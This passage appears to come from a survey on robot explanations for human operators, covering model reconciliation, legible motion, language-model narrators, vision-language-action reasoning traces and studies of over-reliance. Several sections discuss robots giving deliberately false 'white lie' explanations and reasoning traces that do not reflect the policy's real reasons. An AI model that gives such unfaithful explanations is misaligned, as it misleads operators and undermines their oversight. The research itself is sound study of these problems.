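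A transparency layer built on this view has to model the person as well as the robot, though the model of the person can be very simple. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) concludes from a study of home robots that they should explain themselves when they do something surprising. Its software stores, for each action, the actions a particular user would expect next. If the user's list for "reach the junction" contained only "turn left", a right turn would trigger a message. Such a list helps the robot decide when to explain, but choosing what to say takes a fuller model of the person's beliefs.

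### Finding the fact that matters

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat the person and the robot as two planners with different models of the same task. Each model contains the starting facts, the goal, and the available actions with their requirements, effects and costs. The robot's plan is the cheapest one in its own model but may look wasteful in the person's. Model reconciliation means correcting the person's model until the robot's plan makes sense in it. An explanation is complete if the robot's plan π becomes the best one:

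C(π, M̂) = C*(M̂)

Here M̂ is the person's model after the corrections, C(π, M̂) is the cost of the robot's plan in that model, and C*(M̂) is the lowest cost of any plan in it. The smallest set of corrections that makes these two costs equal is a minimally complete explanation.

Suppose the robot has to reach a back room, and both corridors at the junction lead there. On the operator's map, the room is 10 seconds away by the left corridor and 40 by the right. The robot has three pieces of information that the map lacks. The floor on the left is weak, so the robot would have to cross it very slowly. Smoke on the right would slow the robot slightly. A door has jammed in another wing.

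| What the robot tells the operator | Left | Right | Best route in the operator's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 s | 40 s | Left |
| Jammed door | 10 s | 40 s | Left |
| Smoke on the right | 10 s | 45 s | Left |
| Weak floor on the left | 60 s | 40 s | Right |
| All three facts | 60 s | 45 s | Right |

The weak floor is enough to explain the right turn, so the tablet can show "The floor on the left is weak" and leave out the rest. A simpler method that reported every difference would give the operator three facts to read instead of one. Another that reported only differences affecting the robot's own route would produce the message about smoke, which would make the right turn look even stranger.

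A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of the Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Someone who knows neither requirement sees it tuck its arm and wonders why. The robot can answer, "I have to tuck my arm before moving," and that is enough until the person learns that the torso must be down too. The robot then seems to have skipped a step, because the person doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A longer explanation that included this fact would still work whatever the person learned later, which makes it a better choice for a crew that will work with the robot for months.

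To find the smallest explanation, the software starts from the person's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, making a new plan each time. In tests on block-stacking puzzles where the person's model and the robot's differed in ten ways, two or three corrections were enough. But the search was slow, taking 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten. Faster computers help, but each extra difference doubles the number of possible combinations of corrections.

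Requiring the robot's plan to be optimal may also be too strict. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need an optimal plan, and points out that optimal planning is undecidable for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous change, such as a draining battery. An operator would probably accept a route that was a second slower than the best one.

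### Two maps of the same building

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a follow-up also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the idea on a simulated search-and-rescue task in which rubble had made one person's map wrong. In the first experiment, participants played the robot and annotated a teammate's map to justify 12 routes. The 12 people who could write as much as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps. Most of the ten who had to be brief gave minimally complete explanations. People therefore seem to explain this way when communication is limited, as it is over a fire brigade's radio.

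In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They saw the robot's route on their own faulty map, could ask for an explanation, and then judged whether the route was the best available. Those who asked usually judged correctly, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

### Doing what the person expects

A robot can avoid having to explain itself by choosing the plan the person would have chosen. Researchers call such behaviour explicable. At the junction, the robot would turn left and creep over the weak floor, which takes 60 seconds instead of 45 but needs no message. If the floor couldn't bear its weight, the robot would not have this option.

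Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the robot weigh the two options while it plans. One way to write the trade-off is to choose the plan with the lowest total of

number of facts to explain + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's best plan)

where α sets how much the designer minds a costlier plan. Turning right requires one fact and no extra time, for a total of 1. Turning left requires no facts but 15 extra seconds. With α at 0.1 per second its total is 1.5, so the robot turns right and explains. With α at 0.05 the total is 0.75, so the robot turns left and says nothing.

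The 2018 experiments included all three kinds of plan.

| The robot's plan | Average number of facts to explain | Average cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Its own best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| A compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| The plan the person expects | 0 | 16 |

The averages come from different sets of problems, so the exact ratios mean little, but acting as expected clearly made the robot's routes much less efficient. It also did not remove the need for explanations, since participants asked for one about a third of the time even when the route was the best on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which made people cautious. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20 and asking for an explanation took away 5, so asking raised the expected score if it improved the chance of a correct answer by more than about seven percentage points. They also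 point out that people are imperfect planners, who can have the right map and still fail to see that a route is the best one on it.

For a fire crew, a more serious drawback of explicable behaviour is that it leaves the person's model wrong. If the robot crosses the weak floor to avoid explaining a different route, the operator still doesn't know the floor is weak and may send a firefighter over it.

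### Explaining a little at a time

When several facts matter, an operator who hears them all at the start has to remember them until they become relevant. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, spread the facts over the task. Before each action, their software checks whether the person would expect it and supplies a fact only if they would not. The search robot would mention the weak floor when it reached the junction. It would mention the jammed door only if it later avoided that wing.

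The facts can interact, so a later one may make an earlier action look wrong again. One version of the software therefore keeps the whole plan so far consistent with what the person expects. Another considers only the next action, assuming that a busy person won't look back at earlier ones. The third accepts any plan that is equally good in the person's model, as long as it starts with the same actions as the robot's plan.

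Participants supervised a simulated Mars rover while solving puzzles that kept them busy. The experimenters had not told them that the rover had limited storage or that its camera needed calibrating. Two of the rover's 30 actions were random insertions, and participants had to mark each action as questionable or not.

| When the robot explained | Facts in total | Correct judgements | Actions questioned |
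|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 5 | 80% | 7.3 |
| Spread out at random | 5 | 75% | 8.8 |
| As needed, whole plan so far | 6 | 86% | 5.3 |
| As needed, next action only | 5 | 85% | 5.3 |
| As needed, any equally good plan | 3 | 87% | 4.9 |

Timing mattered, since spreading the facts out at random was worse than giving them all at once. Participants also reported a significantly lower workload when facts came as needed. But Zakershahrak and colleagues analysed only 94 of 150 responses, discarding those that failed to identify both random actions. The results therefore show that well-timed facts reduce false alarms but can't show whether they help people catch a robot's real mistakes. The number discarded was, however, similar in every group (10 to 12 out of 30).

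### Correcting a teammate's mistake

The gap can also lead the person to make mistakes. A firefighter who doesn't know about the weak floor may walk onto it, whatever the robot does. Aaquib Tabrez and colleagues treat such behaviour as evidence of a mistaken reward function, meaning that the person is planning sensibly but has the wrong idea of what to avoid.

Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the firefighter knows about the floor. A firefighter who knows would head left 10% of the time, compared with 80% for one who doesn't. If the firefighter heads left, the probability that they know falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 11%, and the robot should tell them about the floor.

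*Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming* (Tabrez, 2024) summarizes a test of this approach in which people solved a colour-based sudoku with a robot arm. When the robot explained the mistake a player was about to make, the rate of irreversible mistakes was 20%, compared with 80% when it gave no justification. The effect is large, but a robot can work out which moves are wrong from the rules of a puzzle, whereas a search robot could be mistaken about the floor it is searching.

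The wording of an explanation matters as well as its timing. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021) gives the example of a visitor fleeing a burning building who is told that there is a fire near Conference Room 3. A visitor who doesn't know where that room is can do little with the warning, but could act on "the north half of the building is on fire". The paper's software simulates the route the person seems likely to take, finds the hazards on it, and picks the set of phrases that covers them with the lowest total penalty. Phrases that also rule out the safe route are penalized heavily.

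The chosen phrase may be partly false, because some of the north half may not be burning. This hardly matters to a visitor who only needs to get out, but a firefighter who believed it might leave rooms unsearched. Chakraborti and colleagues had avoided this problem by allowing only corrections that agree with the robot's own model. They noted that without this rule, a planner could give explanations that are false according to that model, and they raised the question of whether such white lies are ethical.

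Tabrez also reports later work on how a robot should justify the actions it recommends. Justifications based on the robot's policy made people comply more and decide faster, while those based on the environment made the robot seem more interpretable and trustworthy. He recommends policy-based justifications when the robot is highly competent or the person is not, a condition that guards against over-reliance.

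### Letting the movement show the goal

A robot can sometimes close the gap without words through legible motion, which lets an observer work out the robot's goal early. The search robot could drift towards the right-hand wall well before the junction, so that the operator can anticipate the turn. Unlike explicable behaviour, legible motion can be unexpected, as long as it reveals the goal.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, applied the idea to robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while the robot guesses which object the user wants and helps to reach it. If a cup and a box of tissues lie in nearly the same direction, the shortest path looks the same for both, and the user can't tell whether the robot has guessed correctly. Their software scores how clearly a movement a points to the guessed goal g:

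L(a) = log P(a | g) − log P(a | g′)

P(a | g) is the probability that someone heading for g would make movement a, and g′ is the goal most easily confused with g. A straight movement that is equally likely for both objects has a score L of 0. A swerve with a probability of 0.6 for the tissues and 0.2 for the cup scores log 3, or about 1.1. The robot then picks the movement with the highest λL + Q, where Q rewards getting closer to the goal and λ sets how much clarity counts.

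In a simulation with 20 people, the system paused halfway and asked which of two targets the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, participants were right in 54% of trials, hardly better than guessing, compared with 96% for moderately legible motion and 99% for the most legible motion. However, the most legible motion was not better to work with, and some participants found it too assertive. In a test with a real robot arm and 15 people, legible motion reduced the effort users put into steering by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

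Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. The user should easily notice a clear movement towards the wrong object, but the system also takes more control as its confidence rises, so the user might have to work against it. They also used only two targets. In a corridor with six doors, the robot would have fewer ways to move that clearly indicate one door.

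### Teaching the person, and asking the person

A crew could also correct its expectations in training. In mathematics lessons, pupils who find and explain the error in a wrong answer tend to remember the method better. Narayan (2025) tried this approach with simulated robots in two grid worlds in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*. One group predicted the robot's route, a second predicted the route and explained its predictions, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. The wrong routes were based on common mistakes in an earlier study.

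Narayan's results supported none of the six hypotheses. The 39 participants did about equally well in every group straight after training, as did the 30 who returned a day or so later. The groups that received written explanations improved slightly between the two tests while the other group declined, but these differences were not significant. With 8 to 12 people per group at the second test, the study could have missed a real benefit.

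Sometimes the robot has misunderstood the person. A robot that learns from demonstrations can't tell whether people ignored something because it doesn't matter or because they were busy. If firefighters drive the search robot slowly past every doorway but at varying distances from the walls, the distance may be unimportant, or they may not have thought about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this variation to find the neglected feature. The robot then says it is uncertain about that feature and asks for new demonstrations.

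Twelve people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug across a table. The learned reward improved by 0.021 on average after the robot named the feature. It worsened by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its current behaviour instead. These changes are small on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst movement to the best. The improvement also depended on the software giving the new demonstrations more weight on the named feature. Without this weighting, the reward worsened by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature.

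When the robot named the feature, participants overwhelmingly reported concentrating on it, while those who only watched the robot often picked the wrong feature. But workload did not differ significantly, and equal numbers preferred watching the robot and getting the explanation (five each). The experimenters made sure that the robot always named the right feature, but a robot that named the wrong one would direct its teachers' attention away from the real problem.

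### How well a robot can know what someone expects

All these methods assume that the robot has a good enough model of the person. Most of the experiments guaranteed this. Chakraborti and colleagues gave participants the faulty map, and Zakershahrak and colleagues chose which facts to withhold, so the experimenters knew what was missing. A participant may still have guessed that a camera needs calibrating. In a real fire, what the operator believes also depends on radio messages, earlier jobs and what a colleague said on the way in. The robot observes very little of this.

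People also differ in how they reason. *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* (Luebbers, 2024) describes human decision-making as noisy and hard to quantify. Tabrez and colleagues assume that a person plans rationally and errs only about rewards. The written explanations in Narayan's study partly support this assumption. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 mostly reasoned about the costs and rewards behind the robot's behaviour, and they generally predicted it better than the rest. The other ten mostly copied earlier examples, restated the task or reasoned in some other way, so a model of a rational planner would fit them poorly. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) reports that the more human-like a robot appears, the more people expect explanations that refer to mental capacities.

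*Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study that found language models unreliable at estimating what a person believes, though that result predates today's much stronger models. The paper also reviews eight studies of robots and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. None checked whether the explanations matched the robot's own reasoning.

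A rough model can still be useful if its mistakes do little harm. Suppose a message takes two seconds of the operator's attention, while an unexplained turn leads an operator who doesn't know about the floor to waste 30 seconds calling the robot back. If the robot estimates an 80% chance that the operator knows, silence wastes an average of 0.2 × 30 = 6 seconds, so it should send the message. At 95%, silence wastes an average of only 1.5 seconds, so it should stay silent. The danger is that a robot with a high but mistaken estimate will stay silent when the operator most needs the message.

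The operator can reduce this risk by asking about the plan. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the question "why not left?" becomes a temporary constraint on the planner, which then produces a plan that goes left. The operator can compare the two plans' times, 60 seconds and 45 seconds. The software needs no model of the operator, because the question shows what the operator expected, but asking takes time.

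Learned policies pose a different problem because model reconciliation needs a robot model made of named facts and actions. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) notes that experts typically link such descriptions to the robot's software by hand for each robot. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) assumes that the robot stores a missing cup under a name like "green mug", not as an unlabelled blob. For a network without such names, engineers could give the layer a separate map and planner, which it could use to find that the weak floor justifies the right turn. The message would be true of the building and useful to the firefighter, but it would not be faithful to the network's decision if the network turned right for another reason.

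## Having a language model speak for the robot

Most explanation software answers only the questions its engineers planned for. Hayes and Shah's system could answer "When do you turn right?" because it had a template for questions of that form. An operator at the junction might instead ask "What's wrong with the left side?" or "Are you coming back for it?" A language model can interpret such questions and word an answer to suit the person who asked, without a template for each one.

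People also ask about what a robot does. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that a user will ask why the robot didn't go to the kitchen, not why its pose estimation failed. So the explanation software has to work out which part of the robot the question concerns, and a language model can help with that too.

Engineers can have a language model speak for a robot in two ways. An outside narrator reads the robot's logs, its sensor data or a readable copy of its policy, and writes about what the robot did. SySLLM's written summaries and HiBRIDGE's sentences came from outside narrators. A speaking policy writes text itself and then acts. The two are easy to confuse because the tablet could show "Turning right because of a warm patch" in either case. But a robot with an outside narrator would turn right even with the narrator switched off, whereas a speaking policy produces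 the sentence and the turn with the same network.

### From a recording to a sentence

One of the failure-review tools in Walker's dissertation is an outside narrator called RONAR. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a one-armed robot that did four household jobs, such as carrying a dirty cup to the sink. The 70 recordings contained 76 failures. Each recording holds minutes of video and a stream of sensor readings, so RONAR first has to select which moments to describe.

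The software divides the recording into frames 0.2 seconds apart, about 1,018 on average. Each frame combines the camera image, the positions of the robot's joints and the current stage of its program. For every frame, the software measures how much the image shifted and how far the robot moved, in standard deviations above the average for the task. It adds up the above-average amounts, marks a key event when the total passes 80, and then resets the total to zero. If the robot made a turn that measured two standard deviations above average on both, each frame would add 4 to the total, and a key event would follow after about four seconds. Every change of stage, such as from "pick up cup" to "go to sink", is also a key event.

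This leaves about 30 frames to describe, but only 62% of the failures had a key event within 1.5 seconds. Stage changes alone caught 57% with 12 frames, so the motion measurements added little. They also work poorly when a robot is stuck, because a motionless robot adds nothing to the total. If the search robot got stuck against rubble, the operator might read nothing about it until the program moved on to another stage.

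The software writes three summaries of each key event. The first lists nearby objects and their positions, the second puts the joint readings into words, and the third gives the overall task, the current stage and the outcomes of earlier stages. A language model receives these summaries along with everything it has already narrated, so it can continue the account without repeating itself. Users choose among a short alert, a plain description and a version with all the numbers. At the junction, the alert might be "Turning right, radio signal weak", while a technician could read the track speeds and temperatures in the numerical version.

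The language model's explanations of failures were 11% better when it received summarized data instead of raw readings. The model was GPT-4o, and today's much stronger models may need less of this preparation.

Twenty-four people then reviewed four recorded failures, each with a different display, and typed when the robot had failed and why. The displays were plain video, video with graphs of the sensor readings, key frames, and key frames with narration. Participants were fastest and most accurate with the narrated key frames. Adding graphs to the video did not make them more accurate, so people seem to need help finding the relevant data more than they need extra data.

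These results apply better to a technician reviewing an incident than to an operator at a junction. Participants knew there was a failure to find, used each display only once and saw only the cup task. RONAR was also slow, because the language model had to write the summaries before the narration.

### Working back to a cause

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) describes an earlier narrator that focuses on causes. In one example, a robot fails to boil water. The software prompts a language model to judge whether the robot achieved each subgoal in turn, such as picking up the pot and putting it in the sink. The first "no" is at 0:44, when the pot should be on the stove but the burner and the gripper are both empty. The software then gives the model the record up to that moment, including the sound of something falling at 0:36, and prompts it for the cause. The model's output is that the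 robot dropped the pot on its way to the stove.

If the robot achieves every subgoal and the task still fails, the software looks for the error in the plan. In another example, the robot put the pot on one burner and turned on a different one.

In 100 simulated failures, human judges accepted 88% of the explanations when the robot had carried out its plan badly and 84% when the plan itself was wrong. These figures fell to 69% and 79% in 30 failures with a real arm, where the software had to recognize objects from camera images instead of getting the correct labels from the simulator. A planner that received the explanations corrected 79% of the badly executed simulated tasks, compared with 42% without them.

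Wang and colleagues found that RONAR explained failures about 11% better than REFLECT. However, their robot had no microphone, so REFLECT worked without sound. In the earlier tests with a real arm, removing sound cut the share of correct explanations for badly executed plans from 69% to 50%. RONAR's advantage may therefore not hold for a robot with a microphone.

The tests with the real arm also show a limit of explanations that come from outside the robot's policy. A person moved the arm by remote control, imitating a robot's mistakes, so there was no policy to explain. REFLECT could still explain the failures because its explanations are about events. It could establish that a pot fell, for example, but not why a learned policy gripped it too loosely.

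A language model given the search robot's log could easily write that the robot turned right because of the warm patch, even if the network had responded to something else. Fluent explanations like this can encourage people to rely on a robot too much.

### Asking the right part of the robot

HEXAR gives the language model less irrelevant material, so the model makes up less. Love and colleagues built it for a home-assistance robot with five parts: a planner, navigation, speech, a routine for asking people for help, and a program that recommends pizzas. Each part has its own explainer. The explainer for the help routine uses a causal method that Love and others had developed for behaviour trees. The pizza explainer finds the ingredient that most affected the recommendation, and the speech explainer uses a fixed template. Language models explain the planner and the navigation from their records.

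When a user asks a question, a selector checks whether any part of the robot failed during the latest task. If one did, that part's explainer answers. Otherwise a language model chooses the explainer that best fits the question.

The researchers staged 20 situations, such as a blocked path or a person who refused to help, and varied the instructions and questions to produce 180 cases. They compared HEXAR with a version that ran all five explainers and merged their answers, and with a single language model that received the same data.

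| System | Gave the root cause | Included a false statement | Correct overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.73 s |
| All five explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.05 s |
| One language model | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.86 s |

Merging the answers introduced mistakes even when one of them gave the right reason. In one case, the robot couldn't drive because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR gave only that reason. The merged answer also gave it, but falsely added that the robot's plan had been wrong.

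An answer in under two seconds would be fast enough for the junction. The selector chose the right explainer in 179 of the 180 cases, but each situation had one main cause in one part of the robot. In more complicated situations, its first rule could mislead people. For example, if the search robot's loudspeaker had just failed, an operator who asked about its right turn might get an answer about the loudspeaker. Three of the researchers graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them, but the researchers did not test whether the explanations helped users.

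HEXAR also needs a good explainer for each part. If a neural network chooses the corridor, engineers still have to find a way to explain that network, such as reward bars, before the selector can use that method.

### Fixing the facts before the wording

*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to word the robot's explanations. The facts come from an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations with rules for drawing conclusions. The software stores the robot's experience as short statements such as "Plan X has cost 0" and "Plan Y has cost 3". It then applies a rule to infer that plan X has the lower cost.

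They tried this with a robot arm that helps a person inspect 12 metal cases for computer drives and asks for a second look when it is unsure. They recorded 18 runs and noted the number of inspections, the time taken and how often the robot was unsure. The software classifies a value as typical if it lies in the narrowest range that covers at least 68% of the runs, here 13 of the 18. A run is typical only if all three of its values are.

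Comparing every run with every other gave 153 pairs. For each pair, the software wrote out the relevant statements at three levels of detail, and the language model shortened and simplified them.

| Level of detail | Average words before | Average words after | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 19 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 742 | 105 | 0.87 |
| High | 1,789 | 132 | 0.79 |

Reading the most detailed version aloud would take about 12 minutes, and the shortened one less than a minute. In a separate test, when a follow-up request asked for something even shorter, the language model cut the most detailed explanations from an average of 121 words to 61.

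The similarity scores that Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues treat as evidence of preserved meaning only compare how often each word appears. "Plan X is shorter than plan Y" and "Plan Y is shorter than plan X" contain the same words, so they would score a perfect 1. A language model that swapped left and right in a message to a firefighter could pass this test. One explanation was 941 words of barely readable bullet points. Each explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds, and the researchers did not test the system with users.

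Even with perfect wording, an ontology's facts about the two corridors might not be the network's reasons for turning right.

### When the policy writes before it moves

A speaking policy is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a language instruction into robot movements. Many VLAs are built on language models, which generate text in small pieces, each based on the ones before it. Engineers can therefore train a VLA to generate a reasoning trace, text presented as its reasoning, before it produces a movement.

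One version of this is embodied chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps that include physical details, such as where objects are in the camera image.

| Part of the trace | At the junction |
|---|---|
| Plan | Search both corridors, then return |
| Current step | Search the right corridor |
| Reason | The right side is warmer |
| Positions | Doorway at the right edge of the image, rubble at the lower left |
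| Movement | Turn right |

The network then produces the track speeds. If x stands for the camera image and the instruction, z for the trace and a for the action, the two steps are

P(z, a | x) = P(z | x) × P(a | x, z)

The first factor is the probability that the network writes this trace, and the second is the probability that it takes this action after writing it. The trace can improve the action, for example by making the network locate the doorway before steering towards it. But the second factor also depends on x, so the network still has the camera image when it chooses the track speeds, and it could turn right because of something in the image that the trace doesn't mention.

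The training data can weaken the connection further. Recordings of robots at work rarely include a commentary, so engineers can generate one with other software. An object detector locates the objects, a program works out the movement from the robot's recorded path, and a language model adds a plan and a reason that fit what the robot did next. The VLA then learns to give reasons that the language model guessed.

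Developers use traces of different lengths. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (2025) writes only a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then carries it out. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released later that year, alternates between reasoning in ordinary language and moving. The company presents this text partly as a way for people to follow the robot's behaviour. Longer traces can give the operator more information, but they take longer to write, which matters when the robot has to react quickly.

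### A car that names what it sees

In September 2026, Chemello reported in *New MIT Study Explores Improving Autonomous Driving Tech* on a car that can tell people what it sees and what it is doing. Motional, the driverless-car company that worked on the project with MIT, gives the title of the underlying paper as *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. The paper appeared in *Nature* on 2 September. Eoin Kenny led the work, and Julie Shah, of Hayes and Shah, was one of the two senior authors.

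*System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) describes CW-Net, which translates the reasoning of the network that plans the car's movements into concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", without changing how well the car drives. CW-Net is neither a separate system that narrates from logs nor a policy that reasons in text.

On a private track, these explanations helped safety drivers, who sit ready to take over, predict the car's behaviour more accurately. A larger simulation study with non-experts had similar results. The concepts can be useful even when the car is wrong. If it brakes on an empty road and displays "approaching stopped vehicle", the driver can tell that it has misread the scene. A narrator working from an accurate record of the road might have made up a more sensible reason.

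Zewe describes the concepts as faithful to the car's decisions. Showing that they help people predict the car's behaviour would not be enough to establish this, since a wrong reason can also help people predict it. The main attraction of language is that people can ask follow-up questions, which short phrases such as "close to cyclist" don't allow. A language model could turn the phrases into a conversation, but it might add reasons that weren't in them.

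Whichever design they choose, engineers have to establish how the words are connected to the robot's action. An outside narrator's words depend on the records it receives, which may not contain the policy's reasons. With a speaking policy, engineers can change the trace and watch what the robot does. If they replaced "the right side is warmer" with "the left side is warmer" and the robot still turned right, that would show that its action need not follow the reason given to the operator.

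## Giving operators evidence of reliability instead of reasons

To decide whether to stop the robot when it turns right, an operator needs to know how likely the turn is to be a mistake, not why the robot made it. Suppose that letting a wrong turn go ahead wastes 60 seconds and stopping a correct one wastes 15. If the turn is correct with probability p, the operator should stop the robot when 60(1 − p) is greater than 15p, or when p is below 80%. A reason for the turn, such as a warm patch, helps with this decision only if it improves the operator's estimate of p. Giving the operator an accurate figure for p would be more direct, and nobody would have to check whether an explanation on the tablet matched how the network worked.

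Sceptics add that reasons can make the estimate worse, because a good reason sounds convincing even when the robot is wrong. They can cite Wang and colleagues' study of a scouting robot, in which people who saw confidence percentages decided at least as well as people who saw sensor readings. But most of their evidence comes from decision support, in which software recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice.

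### Reasons that persuade without informing

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies that had found explanations helpful, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. The explanations could have helped just by making people defer to the AI more, so for their own study they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

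Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT answer. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

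On the beer and LSAT questions, explaining only the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt their performance when it was wrong. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes without help.

Fluent text has a similar effect. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict students' results or adults' incomes with help from a language model. Adding written explanations to the model's predictions didn't make people more accurate, but there was evidence that they followed the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Conversation may be even more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants that talked with people persuaded them 42%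 of the time, compared with 17% for fixed hints.

### When explanations do help

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends on the task. In the first experiment, 27 people had to infer the missing panel in picture puzzles. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

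In the next two experiments, groups of 20 people each answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six. Cohen and colleagues measured how often people accepted the AI's right answers and how often they found the correct answer themselves when the AI was wrong.

| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
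| Picture puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT questions | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT questions | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT questions | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The experiment doesn't establish that explanations hid the AI's errors, although the gap between 16.2% and 37.5% seems to support the sceptics strongly. The test for any difference in recovery among the four kinds of support on the picture puzzles gave p = 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and accuracy didn't differ significantly among them either. An earlier version of the paper used the gap to argue for a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations raise confidence and reliance but don't improve performance, and sometimes worsen it. The latest version, from November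 2026, is more cautious.

Even a significant gap would have been hard to interpret, because differences in the puzzles or the networks could have caused it. The explanations came from a language model and the probabilities from a different network, and the researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%.

Contrary to the sceptics' view, explanations helped on the LSAT questions. People who saw the language model's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, significantly more often than any other group, and were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. (The paper gives identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so one set may be a copying error, but follow-up tests support the accuracy result.) The prompt asked the model to comment on every answer choice, which may have helped people compare them. A verbal argument about a verbal question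 is also easier to check than a description of a visual pattern. Similarly, "the left corridor is blocked" could help an operator who can see the corridor on camera, but a reason that can't be checked might persuade operators without helping them.

### From advice to a moving robot

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that in about 90% of the reliance studies it reviewed, people made their own decision first, then saw the AI's advice and could revise. The search robot, however, turns at the junction before the operator has decided anything. Bansal and colleagues' participants took about 17 seconds to judge a review and a minute to answer an LSAT question, and in that time the robot could be well down the corridor.

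Someone who rejects advice on an LSAT question can still see the whole question and only has to pick another answer. A robot operator, by contrast, sees the building largely through the robot's sensors and has to steer the robot after rejecting its choice. The operator may also be watching something else when the robot goes wrong. Experiments on explanations in real-time teamwork are therefore a better guide to the operator's decision at the junction, but the decision-support results show that a reason can be convincing without being informative.

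### Success rates and past failures

The simplest alternative to giving operators a reason is to show them the robot's record. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how people without robotics training use such records. Robot foundation models, which include many VLAs, can attempt a wide range of tasks, so a user may well ask for a task that nobody has tested.

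The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Each participant considered 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle to the refrigerator, with different combinations of four kinds of information: the robot's estimated success rate on the task, its most likely failure, its success rate on a similar task, and a typical failure on that similar task. Participants then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, with the outcome chosen at random according to its real success rate.

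Higher success rates made people more comfortable with the robot, as they should. But the estimated success rate was the only information that significantly improved people's predictions of whether the robot would succeed, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. Always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate, because the robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers inferred predictions from confidence ratings and counted a neutral rating as a prediction of failure. The estimates were unrealistically good, since they were real test results presented as the robot's own forecasts.

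Most participants found descriptions of failures useful too. The owner of a vase can't tell from an 80% success rate whether a robot that fails will leave the vase on the table or drop it. In a follow-up with 14 people who watched a real robot shelve soup cans, one worried about a can falling on a ceramic floor. A firefighter who read that the search robot "missed people lying behind furniture in three of 20 drills" would know where to look again.

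### Stated confidence and calibration

A robot's success rate summarizes many attempts, while its confidence figure can change at every junction. The figure is calibrated if it matches how often the robot is right. For example, a robot that reports 75% confidence at each of 100 junctions should choose well at about 75 of them.

| Robot | Stated confidence | Right choices |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% at 50 junctions, 60% at the other 50 | 45 of 50, then 30 of 50 |
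| B | 75% at all 100 | 75 of 100 |
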